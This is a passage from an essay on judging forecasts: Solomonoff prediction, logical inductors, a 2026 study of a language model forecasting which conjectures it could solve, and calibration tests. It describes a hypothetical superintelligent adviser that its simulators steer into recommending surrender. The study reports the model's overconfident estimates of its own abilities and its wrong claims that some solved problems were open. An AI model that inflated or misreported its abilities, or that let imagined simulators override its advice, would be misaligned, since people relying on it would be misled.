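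We can approximate this number from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2⁻ⁿ whenever a new program of *n* bits prints *x*. The total only goes up and approaches the right value, but we can't tell how much is still missing. We call such a quantity semi-computable. Widening the class of predictors from computable to semi-computable succeeds in one respect, because the wider class contains predictors that do as well as every other member, up to a constant. Putnam showed that the computable class has no such predictor.

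The repair has two drawbacks. Some programs print *x* and then nothing more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than 100%. The forecasts are also harder to compute than the probabilities they are calculated from. The forecast of a 1 after *x* is the probability of *x* followed by a 1, divided by the probability of *x*. The computer's approximations of both probabilities rise as it runs, so their ratio can rise or fall.

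Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that the forecasts are not even semi-computable, meaning that no algorithm can approximate them from below. Suppose one could. We would write 1s until the approximate forecast of another 1 passed 50%, as it must if the predictor learns computable patterns, then write a 0, and repeat. The predictor would give each of these 0s less than 50%, so it would never learn the sequence. This is a contradiction, because the sequence is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. We can still approximate the forecasts in a weaker sense, with values that converge to the forecasts but may move away from them along the way.

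Anyone who wants an actual forecast has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, no one can compute the forecast. Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who drops the computability requirement would want the repaired version, when the plain mixture over computable hypotheses at least gives ordinary probabilities. Defenders can call the repair the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements, but Sterkenburg replies that it could equally be called unsatisfactory on both, and concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

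The predictor might still serve as an ideal to approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work that trained neural networks to imitate it, using the output of random programs, and they see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg thinks the claim that a method approximates the predictor has little content. For any computable forecasting method, we can choose a universal computer and a limit on its running time that make the method an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. Telling developers to approximate the predictor then amounts to telling them to consider many hypotheses.

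### Which computer?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two short Python programs, one that prints 0s forever and one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. The all-0s program is shorter in Python, but in another language the program that switches to 1s could be a single instruction. Each universal computer has its own language and therefore its own weights.

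In the example with three programs, suppose the table gives the program lengths for computer A. On computer B, "always 1" takes 8 bits and "four 1s, then only 0s" takes 3.

| 1s seen so far | Probability of another 1, computer A | Probability of another 1, computer B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 98.5% |

The differences between universal computers matter to anyone who has to act before their forecasts converge. The usual defense is that the forecasts almost surely do converge, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the probabilities they give to a sequence differ by at most a constant factor. The table shows this convergence, but someone who has to act after the fourth 1 still has to choose between 94.3% and 5.7%. A third computer could have a short program for a switch after ten 1s,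 or after a million. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that universal predictors can spread their probabilities in any way over sequences of a given finite length.

The probability the predictor gives to Bigfoot being in the next room also depends on the language used to describe the world. If an ordinary language needs 30 more bits to describe the world with Bigfoot there than without him, the odds are about one in a billion. In a language with a built-in instruction for Bigfoot, the two descriptions could be equally long, and the predictor would give him 50%. The theory treats the 30-bit difference as negligible because it is a constant. It is negligible over a million forecasts, but not for a single forecast about one room.

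One reply is to restrict the theory to claims that are true for every universal computer, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) proposes. For example, the probability of another 1 approaches 100% as a run of 1s grows, whichever universal computer we choose. But this doesn't give us a forecast after four 1s, or after any other particular number.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over all universal computers and shifts weight towards those that predict the data well. But the computers also need starting weights. Young proves that every such average is equivalent to Solomonoff's predictor on some universal computer, so choosing the weights is another way of choosing the computer.

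Ebtekar and colleagues give the computer access to everything the forecaster already has, such as stored files and the web, instead of looking for a neutral language. A hypothesis gets a high weight if a short program can find or build it from there. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it. They prove that a rival can beat this predictor by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the forecaster lacked. Losing to a program that contains next year's sports results is not a concern, because nobody could write that program today.

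This is a good reason not to judge a forecaster against a clairvoyant, and it fits the idea that a probability is relative to an information base. It does less to settle the dispute about Bigfoot, because the theorem limits the total loss over a whole sequence and its constant depends on the choice of computer. The man may also have reports of Bigfoot sightings that his neighbor lacks, in which case the right answer for him could differ from his neighbor's.

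### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's predictor answer the complaint about language by appealing to convergence, and the complaint that nobody can compute the predictor by appealing to approximations. Neth argues that these answers don't work together.

Solomonoff predictors on different computers converge because none of them gives probability zero to anything that another gives positive probability. Computable approximations lack this property. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. A different approximation may give that sequence positive probability, and their predictions may then never converge.

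In Neth's simplest case, a forecaster treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Putnam's construction produces an endless run of 0s, and the forecaster gives each one a probability of 50%. Another forecaster starts with half its weight on the fair coin and half on "always 0". After ten 0s, it gives 99.95% to another 0. Both forecasters are computable, and their forecasts differ more as their shared evidence grows.

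We could admit only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible. All of them would then have to rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, but a universal predictor was meant to avoid such assumptions. Or a user could say that their real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that the approximations are only tools for estimating them. Neth doubts that anyone can have such probabilities, because a physical person or AI system can plausibly represent and act on only computable ones.

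The dilemma is a bigger problem for someone who wants to use the predictor than for someone who only wants to define correct probabilities by it, because a definition doesn't have to be something we can run. But anyone who uses the predictor only as a definition still has to choose a computer, and can no longer hope that approximations will make that choice harmless.

### Computable worlds and simulated observers

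Matolcsi sets aside the problem of computing the predictor and objects to its definition, questioning the assumption that a program produces everything we observe. He recalls a thought experiment by Wei Dai in which trustworthy aliens say they own a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer can do. A prior that contains only computable worlds gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

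A defender can appeal to the regret bound, which doesn't require a computable world. Even if the aliens are telling the truth, the mixture will do almost as well as any computable forecaster. This is a good reason to use the predictor if one could, but it changes the standard. The forecast now counts as right because no available method does much better in the long run, even though it may be far from the truth about the aliens. Adding a halting oracle to the predictor doesn't help either. Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument can be repeated at every higher level of computability.

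Matolcsi's other argument is about simulated observers. The predictor forecasts a stream of observations, so a program that describes a universe must also specify where in it the observer is. More than one place may fit the observations, because an advanced civilization could simulate minds that see exactly what we see. Those simulated observers would also count in the forecast.

They might even dominate it, because we seem to live in a brief and unusual period in which our species will either spread to other planets or die out. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and a thousand years is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's life, so in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this period on one planet accounts for roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁸ of the galaxy's energy. Matolcsi supposes a one-in-a-billion chance that a civilization spends a billionth of its resources on simulating people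 in such a period. If it harvests the whole galaxy, the expected share of energy spent on these simulations is 10⁻¹⁸, about two billion times as large.

The forecast for rain would then depend mostly on what the simulators intend to show us. In an earlier essay, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi imagines a government asking a superintelligent adviser whether to fight an alien neighbor or give up territory. Ordinary reasoning favors war, but the adviser concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers will reward surrender, so it recommends surrender.

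Solomonoff's predictor weights observers by how easily a program can locate them, so even one simulation in an easily described spot of a simple universe could be enough to influence it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post, according to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, an essay by a skeptic. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu stresses that beings in the other universe who want us to act in certain ways have a reason to change our predictions by altering their simulation.

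*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the natural reply that if the ideal learner gives serious weight to the simulation hypothesis, perhaps we should too, in which case nobody has manipulated the learner. Matolcsi once held this view and later partly gave it up. He thinks we are quite likely to be in a simulation but bets as if we weren't, because decisions matter more outside one.

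All this rests on guesses about civilizations that nobody has observed, and I doubt that it should change anyone's forecast for rain.

Solomonoff's predictor is still hard to use as a standard. To find out what probability of rain it would assign, we would first have to work out which civilizations exist and what they choose to simulate, which is much harder than forecasting the weather.

### Bigfoot next door

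Nobody can compute the predictor, but that doesn't rule out using it against the man's 50%, because we can know things about a number without being able to calculate it. If the programming language is ordinary and simulators don't interfere, we can be fairly confident that the predictor's probability for Bigfoot is tiny. But the man can reject the language, and the theory provides no reason to prefer ours.

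Even with the language settled, matching the ideal would be the wrong test of a forecast. A reader commenting on Matolcsi's essay imagines a sequence whose first 1,000 bits are the binary digits of pi. Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power and would be almost certain of the next digit. A person who can't work it out says 50%, which is reasonable but far from the ideal. Someone who guesses 99.9% and happens to be right is very close to it. The voter who disliked candidate A's face came close to the physical chance by the same kind of luck. (Logical inductors, a more recent kind of ideal reasoner, address this sort of uncertainty about mathematics.)

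Defending 50% as a fair estimate of the ideal predictor's answer would require another account of what makes an estimate good, because that estimate is itself a judgment under uncertainty. The commenter concludes that we are guessing whether Bigfoot is in the room, not what probability an ideal predictor would assign to it. Solomonoff's predictor is then a useful analogy for good reasoning, as a frictionless plane is for a real slope, but "50% is wrong" doesn't mean "50% is far from Solomonoff's answer".

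One argument against the man, which another commenter suggests, is that he may say "50/50" about anything that either happens or doesn't. His forecast would then carry no information about the room. His method would also have a terrible record. Over 1,000 rooms without Bigfoot, giving Bigfoot a 50% chance each time produces a total log loss of 1,000 bits, while giving a 0.1% chance produces about 1.4 bits. He can still insist that this room is different from all the others, just as a program can switch from 1s to 0s after any number of days. No record of past rooms can refute him, and Solomonoff's predictor can't either until somebody has chosen the computer.

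## Logical inductors and uncertainty about mathematics

Most people would say the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7 is about 10%. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses this example to show how strange such a number is. The digit isn't random, so the chance that it is a 7 is either 0 or 1, not 10%. The same applies to any conjecture that is already true or false.

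Some probabilities are still better than others. Yuan notes that a large number *N* has a probability of about 1/ln *N* of being prime, before anyone has tried dividing it by anything. For a 100-digit number, that is roughly 1 in 230. Someone who then notices that the number is odd should double that probability. A forecaster who says 50% has done worse, even though the number was already either prime or composite.

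The laws of probability rule out such answers. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies, in the logician's sense, that the digit is a 7, so a coherent forecaster must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give this argument in *Logical Induction* (2016) and trace the problem back to at least 1950. A forecaster with unlimited computation could be coherent by computing every digit. Every other forecaster is incoherent, and a bookie who has computed one more digit than they have can sell them a bet that is certain to lose.

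### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookie but limit its computing power. They treat a forecaster's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents is a probability of 10%. Each day the forecaster posts prices and has to buy or sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day *n*, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters.

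The bookies are programs called traders, which place orders that depend on the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³.

We value a trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the published theorems under the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across all these valuations and all days, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A **logical inductor** is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

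A market where a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents isn't a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50 before then. From that day on, every share is worth $1, so after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead and still gaining.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the published theorems show that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. This works even if nobody can ever prove either sentence separately.

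### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also built an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the efficiently computable traders and combines them into one large trading firm, adding another trader each day. It caps each trader's losses with a budget and gives less weight to traders further down the list. (Every trader appears with every whole-dollar budget, and bigger budgets also get less weight.)

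The algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm's combined order for day *n* can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Here is an invented example with one sentence and two traders. At a price of *p* dollars, one trader buys 0.60 − *p* shares and has a weight of 1/2, while the other buys 0.90 − *p* shares and has a weight of 1/4. A negative number means selling. The combined order is

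(0.60 − *p*)/2 + (0.90 − *p*)/4,

which is zero at *p* = 0.70. At that price the firm trades nothing and gains nothing. If the firm would buy at every price below $1, the algorithm sets the price at or very near $1, where buying can gain almost nothing.

Such prices always exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. Without this rule, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so no price would bring the trader's order to zero. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must equal zero at some price in between, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many sentences at once.

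The firm's gains add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If some trader could exploit the market, the firm would hold a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains. The budgets and weights limit the firm's losses on all the other traders to at most $2 in total, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficiently computable trader exploits these prices.

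### What the theorems guarantee

The prices can become accurate long before a proof is available. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though no general proof of this exists. The price on day *n* of "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as *n* grows, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. The sum of the prices of the three separate outputs also approaches $1, even if nobody can tell which output is correct.

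The calibration results concern an efficiently computable list of sentences, each provable or refutable from the axioms. Let *pₙ* be the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n*, and let *tₙ* be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

The calibration result for logical inductors applies to any range of prices from *a* to *b*, both rational. Each sentence gets a weight that is zero if its price is outside the range and rises continuously to 1 inside it. The width of the sloping edge may change from day to day by an efficiently computable rule. If the weights add up to infinity, the weighted share of true sentences has a limit point from *a* to *b*, meaning a value it gets arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If the share converges, it converges to that value.

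If too few of the sentences a forecaster gives 80% turn out to be true, it can cheat on calibration by also giving 80% to some sentences it is sure are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a property stronger than calibration.

**Unbiasedness.** Take any weights *wₙ* between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity and that an efficiently computable, continuous rule derives from the prices up to day *n*. They might pick out every tenth sentence, or those whose price is above 50 cents. The average bias is

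*Bₙ* = Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *tᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*,

with both sums running from 1 to *n*. Zero is a limit point of *Bₙ*, and if *Bₙ* converges, it converges to zero.

The "if" matters because sentences can come in clusters. For example, successive clusters might contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, with every sentence in a cluster saying that the same very late digit of pi is even, and each cluster using a different digit. Someone who can't compute these digits should say 50% each time. But the latest complete cluster always holds about 90% of the sentences so far. If its digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences given 50% have been true, and if the next digit is odd, that share drops to about 10% or less by the end of the next cluster. The calibration record therefore looks terrible nearly all the time, even though nobody could make better forecasts without computing the digits.

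**Unbiasedness with feedback.** The bias *Bₙ* converges to zero if the chosen sentences are far enough apart that, roughly, a program can settle each one before the forecaster has to price the next. The exact condition uses a strictly increasing function *f*, with *f*(*n*) > *n*, that a program can compute in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). All the weight must fall on sentences numbered *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3) and so on, and a program must be able to settle sentence *f*(*n*) in at most a constant times *f*(*n* + 1) steps.

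Showing that 10% is right for the digit of pi takes a further result. Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of sentences pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the weighted share of true sentences converges to *p* under every weighting allowed in the unbiasedness theorem. No efficient rule can then pick out an infinite part of the list that is true more or less often than the rest. They prove that *pₙ* converges to *p* for such a list. If the price kept falling well below *p*, a trader could buy each time and profit on average.

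Let the *n*th sentence state that a certain digit of pi is a 7, with the digit's position growing so fast that nobody can compute the digit in time. The sentence's price converges to 10 cents if these digits are pseudorandom with frequency one in ten. A generalization of this result covers the clusters by checking frequencies only on sentences spaced far apart. In the clustered case, the price converges to 50 cents, as it should, despite the awful record.

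### The inductor as a standard

Suppose an AI system gives a conjecture a 30% probability. In the long run, every logical inductor's price for a sentence goes to $1 if the sentence is provable and to $0 if it is refutable. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute it, the price settles strictly between the two. The limits of $1 and $0 are the same numbers as the chances, so they are no more help in evaluating the 30%. The price that matters is the one before a proof is found, and the theory provides very little information about it.

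Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. In their example, every price is set to zero on day 23. Traders can win only a finite amount that day, so the inductor still meets the criterion. A forecaster who gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 0% on day 23 therefore agrees with a legitimate logical inductor.

We can't get around this by waiting until the prices become reliable, because no program can compute how long that takes. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while watching for a day when the price was too low for a sentence that was provable to still have by then. One of the two searches would always succeed, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in general.

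Two logical inductors can also keep giving different prices to the *n*th sentence of a sequence on day *n*, however large *n* gets. The Alignment Forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* constructs such a pair. The *n*th sentence in its sequence states that market A's price for that same sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents. Market A's price has to approach 50 cents, since a price well below would make the sentence true and a price well above would make it false. Market B admits traders with enough computing time to work out A's prices and so tell which sentences are true. B's prices therefore approach $1 for true sentences and zero for false ones. Both markets are logical inductors, yet their prices for the *n*th sentence on day *n* end up almost 50 cents apart.

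Averaging the two prices makes things worse, because the average is near 75 cents when a sentence is true and near 25 cents when it is false. An efficient trader can exploit this by buying the expensive sentences and selling the cheap ones.

The limit on the traders' computing time is also a choice. Another post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, calls the use of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and defines a version with exponential-time traders. This choice matters less than the choice of computer in Solomonoff's predictor, because the post also shows that reading a polynomial-time inductor only on suitable, widely spaced days gives an exponential-time one. But this doesn't help someone who wants a probability for a conjecture before the next of those days.

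The algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". Users also can't direct it to work on a particular conjecture.

The theory can be read as a criterion of quality rather than a table of correct answers. Under this criterion, simple strategies shouldn't be able to make unlimited money from the forecaster. Someone who always gives 50% to "this digit is a 7" would buy and sell $1 shares in that claim at 50 cents, and a trader who kept selling to them would gain about 40 cents per digit on average. Someone who says 10% can't be exploited this way unless the digits have a pattern that an efficient program can find. If there is no such pattern, the 10% is justified without appeal to a chance or to an ideal reasoner's opinion.

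That reading of the theory seems right, and it explains why 10% can be a good forecast of something already settled. But the criterion concerns infinite sequences, so any finite record is compatible with it. To evaluate an actual system, someone has to choose specific betting strategies and calculate how much each would have won on a specific set of questions.

### A hundred conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) reports forecasts that we can examine this way. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes through differential equations. Half were fairly obscure and half somewhat known. The researchers had asked for problems that the model thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, and it gave each a probability between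 0.50 and 0.99. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model worked on all 100 using web search and computation, and separate copies reviewed the work.

These forecasts were about whether the model would settle a conjecture, by proof or counterexample, not whether the conjecture was true. The two probabilities can be very different. A mathematician can be 95% sure that a conjecture is true but think she has only a 5% chance of settling it. Coherence only requires that her probability of finding a valid proof be no higher than her probability that the conjecture is true, and that her probability of finding a valid counterexample be no higher than her probability that it is false.

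Whether a conjecture gets settled depends on the tools, the time and the rule for giving up, none of which affects whether it is true. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the conjecture and another to "this program prints a proof within a billion steps", since that is also a mathematical sentence, but the two probabilities would differ.

Khaitan and colleagues had to remove 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. The model had found two of these while compiling the list, and the other six were in the literature, though the list wrongly described five of them as open. Three more entries were not clear true-or-false questions.

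The remaining two solutions were excluded because they correctly answered the questions as written, but not the intended problems. One question allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation hold automatically, and the model's counterexample used that value. The other left out a technical condition that the original authors had assumed.

That left 87 problems, and the model solved nine. Its solutions included proofs and refutations, which the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean.

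| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Solving nine open problems in three weeks is impressive, but the forecasts were very poor. The average forecast was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%, so the expected calibration error was about 51 percentage points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. Forecasting 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093, though nobody could have known to do that.

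Letting the model choose its own problems may have enlarged the gap. A calibrated forecaster could choose its own problems and still pass, because its high forecasts would come true as often as predicted. But a forecaster with noisy judgment will tend to choose problems whose chances of success it overestimates, so the model might look less overconfident on a list that someone else drew up. The study also doesn't report how much work went into each problem, and the model may have based some forecasts on more time than it got.

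The forecasts did contain some information about which problems were easier. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are useful for ranking problems. The evidence is thin, since one argument settled two linked problems and another family of arguments settled three. When the researchers resampled the 92 problems still open at the time of the forecasts, keeping related problems together, the 95% interval for the 71% figure ran from 41% to 91%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. But related problems can't explain the 51-point gap between forecasts and results.

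The 78 failures are weak evidence about whether those conjectures are true. Other researchers settled three of them after the forecasts, and 75 remained open.

We can also test the forecasts by treating them as market prices. A trader who sold one share in each of the 87 forecast successes, at the model's stated probabilities, would have taken in $53.67 and paid out $9, for a profit of $44.67. The strategy needs no knowledge of geometry, and its expected profit would have been zero if the probabilities had been right. A logical inductor is allowed to lose that much, or any other finite sum, but a mathematician deciding which problems to work on for the next month would do well to discount the model's numbers heavily.

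## What a track record can and cannot prove

The outcomes were enough to show that the model's forecasts about the conjectures were too high, without comparing them to an ideal reasoner's. If a track record can show that a forecaster is bad, perhaps it can also show that one is good, and evaluators would then not need physical chances or ideal inductors.

### Certain of being calibrated

Some forecasters are certain before they start that their record will be good. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid considers a coherent weather forecaster with a single probability distribution over everything she might ever observe. Each day she learns whether it rained, then states the probability of rain tomorrow given all she has seen. An evaluator chooses which days to check. He can use any rule, even one based on her forecasts, as long as he decides whether to check each day before seeing that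 day's weather.

Let *rₙ* be the share of the first *n* selected days on which it rains, and *aₙ* the forecaster's average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that she must give probability 1 to *rₙ* − *aₙ* converging to zero, provided the selection never stops. If the evaluator selects the days on which she forecasts about 30%, she must be certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. She must be just as certain that her average forecast for Tuesdays, or for days that follow a storm, will match the share of those days on which it rains in the long run.

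The proof treats her errors like winnings in a fair game. The error on a selected day is the outcome (1 or 0) minus her forecast, and by her own lights its expected value is zero whatever has happened so far. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of *n* errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*n*), or half a percentage point after 10,000 days. (To prove convergence, Dawid divides the *n*th error by *n*. The variances of these terms add up to at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/4 = π²/24, which is finite, so their sum settles down.)

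Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose that each day the forecaster also names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Over 100 days, the maximum exceeds her figure 80 times. She had already taken all the earlier results into account each time, so by her own probabilities the 100 results were independent tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 80 or more heads is less than one in a billion, yet she must attribute the results to luck and give the next day 50% again, without raising her figure to correct for them. She can still learn about the weather, but she can't coherently conclude that her method of learning is wrong.

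No realistic forecaster is that sure of herself, and Dawid doubts a theory of rationality that requires her to give probability zero to something that plainly could happen. He thinks she should treat her opinions as a hospital treats a diagnostic program, using them while they work and changing them when they conflict with the results. He admits that this approach is incoherent and might not produce better forecasts.

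The statistician Joseph Kadane was less worried in a comment published with Dawid's paper. To have such a distribution, the forecaster would need to decide in advance how she would respond to every possible discovery in meteorology, which nobody can do. Even if she had, no finite run of bad results would contradict a belief about the infinite long run. Kadane also pointed out how little coherence requires. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent and, by Dawid's theorem, certain of being calibrated. An evaluator who doesn't share a forecaster's beliefs therefore learns nothing from her certainty that she is calibrated.

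### A strategy for nature

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes did, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), using an example in which the probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. If the forecast *x* is at most 50%, the probability of rain is *x* + 50%. Otherwise, it is 100% − *x*.

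| Forecast | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature's probability of rain | 60% | 80% | 100% | 40% | 10% |

Nature's probability of rain never equals the forecast, so if the forecaster keeps repeating a value, the frequency of rain on those days approaches a different number. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) mentions a simpler strategy for nature, also used in Putnam's diagonal argument, in which it rains if and only if the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast.

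This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster gives such weather a probability of zero. If she knew that the weather followed Oakes's rule, she couldn't state an honest forecast, since saying 30% would give her a reason to believe 80%.

### Calibration without knowledge

An adversary who chooses the events can guarantee that a forecaster is miscalibrated only by knowing each forecast in advance. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can prevent this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. It can then get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration on any sequence of events, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

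A short proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) treats forecasting as a game against nature. If nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomizing, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest value on a grid, and be calibrated to within the rounding. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference which player commits first in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomize. The forecaster must therefore have one randomized strategy that works against everything nature could do.

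That argument doesn't specify the strategy, but Foster and Hart give a simple one. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and starts by trying each once. It tracks how often rain has followed each value, and the value's error is that frequency minus the value itself. If some value has an error of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise 0% must have a positive error and 100% a negative one, so there must be two neighboring values where the lower has a positive error and the higher a negative one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

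For example, suppose it has rained on 46% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 47% of the days with a 50% forecast. The errors are +6 and −3 points, so the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The last two columns of the table show the old error multiplied by the new one. If the product is positive, the two errors have the same sign, which tends to make the record worse.

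| Forecast | Probability of choosing it | Old error | Product if it rains | Product if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1/3 | +0.06 | +0.036 | −0.024 |
| 50% | 2/3 | −0.03 | −0.015 | +0.015 |
| Weighted average | | | +0.002 | +0.002 |

The average is the same in both columns, so no choice of weather can make the record worse. The average is slightly above zero only because the two forecasts are 10 points apart. Foster and Hart prove that the average calibration error ends up at no more than half a grid step, which is 5 points here and half a point on a grid of whole percentages.

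The guarantee holds even if an adversary who chooses the outcomes knows the procedure, the tallies and the probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but it fails if the adversary can find out which forecast will come up. An adversary who knew whether the forecaster was about to say 40% or 50% could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Real forecasts don't affect the rain, but they might affect what legislators do. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that against an adversary who sees everything except the randomization, the error after *T* forecasts can't in general shrink faster than 1/√*T*. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many forecasts.

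The forecaster doesn't need to randomize if the evaluator smoothly pools nearby forecasts. Against the "rain below 50%" rule, for example, it can alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%. The errors at these two forecasts are large but opposite, so they almost cancel when the evaluator pools them. Foster and Hart construct a procedure that passes every smooth test without randomizing, even if each outcome can depend on the forecast just made.

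Some researchers think "backcasting" would be a better name for what these procedures do. The procedures choose each forecast so that the past record can hardly get worse, without predicting tomorrow's weather.

### Stricter tests

An evaluator could also check parts of the record separately. In the first section's world of alternating rain, the forecaster who always says 50% passes the ordinary test but fails a check of the odd days alone. But *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks at once. The collection can even include every check a computer could carry out, though the forecaster's method is then not computable.

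Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003, which Foster and Vohra explain in their survey. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and anyone who knows the true probabilities would pass it with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Then a forecaster who knows the test but not those probabilities can also pass it with at least the same probability, whatever the outcomes are.

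A test lasting one day shows why. Someone who knows that the probability of rain is 50% has to pass at least 95% of the time. If the test failed a 50% forecast when it rained, or when it stayed dry, that person would fail at least half the time. The test must therefore pass a 50% forecast whether or not it rains, so someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass by saying 50%. For longer tests the minimax argument works again, because a forecaster who knew nature's randomized strategy would know the true probabilities and so would pass. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much. To the forecaster, a secret test is a random mixture of known tests, and the theorem applies to that mixture too.

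Foster and Vohra recommend proper scoring rules for comparing two forecasters. But to pass or fail a single forecaster by its log loss, an evaluator would have to know the best achievable score.

Later results extend Sandroni's theorem to tests that can run forever, as long as they look only at forecasts the forecaster really made. The known ways out all give something up. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, for instance, construct a calibration test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate, but it fails a genuine expert for some true distributions. (These distributions form a small set in a technical sense from topology.)

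A test can also use limits on computation to distinguish informed forecasters from ignorant ones. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised such a test, described in the 2011 survey, for outcomes that spell out a large number followed by its factors. The test fails a forecaster who didn't give the correct factors a high probability. Someone who knows how nature produces the sequence can do this easily, but an ignorant forecaster would have to factor the number, and researchers think an efficient way to do that is unlikely to exist. The test itself is quick, because checking factors only takes multiplication.

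So a forecaster with limited computing power can't fake every test, but it can still fake ordinary calibration, because Foster and Hart's procedure needs only eleven tallies and a way to randomize.

### Two forecasters on the same questions

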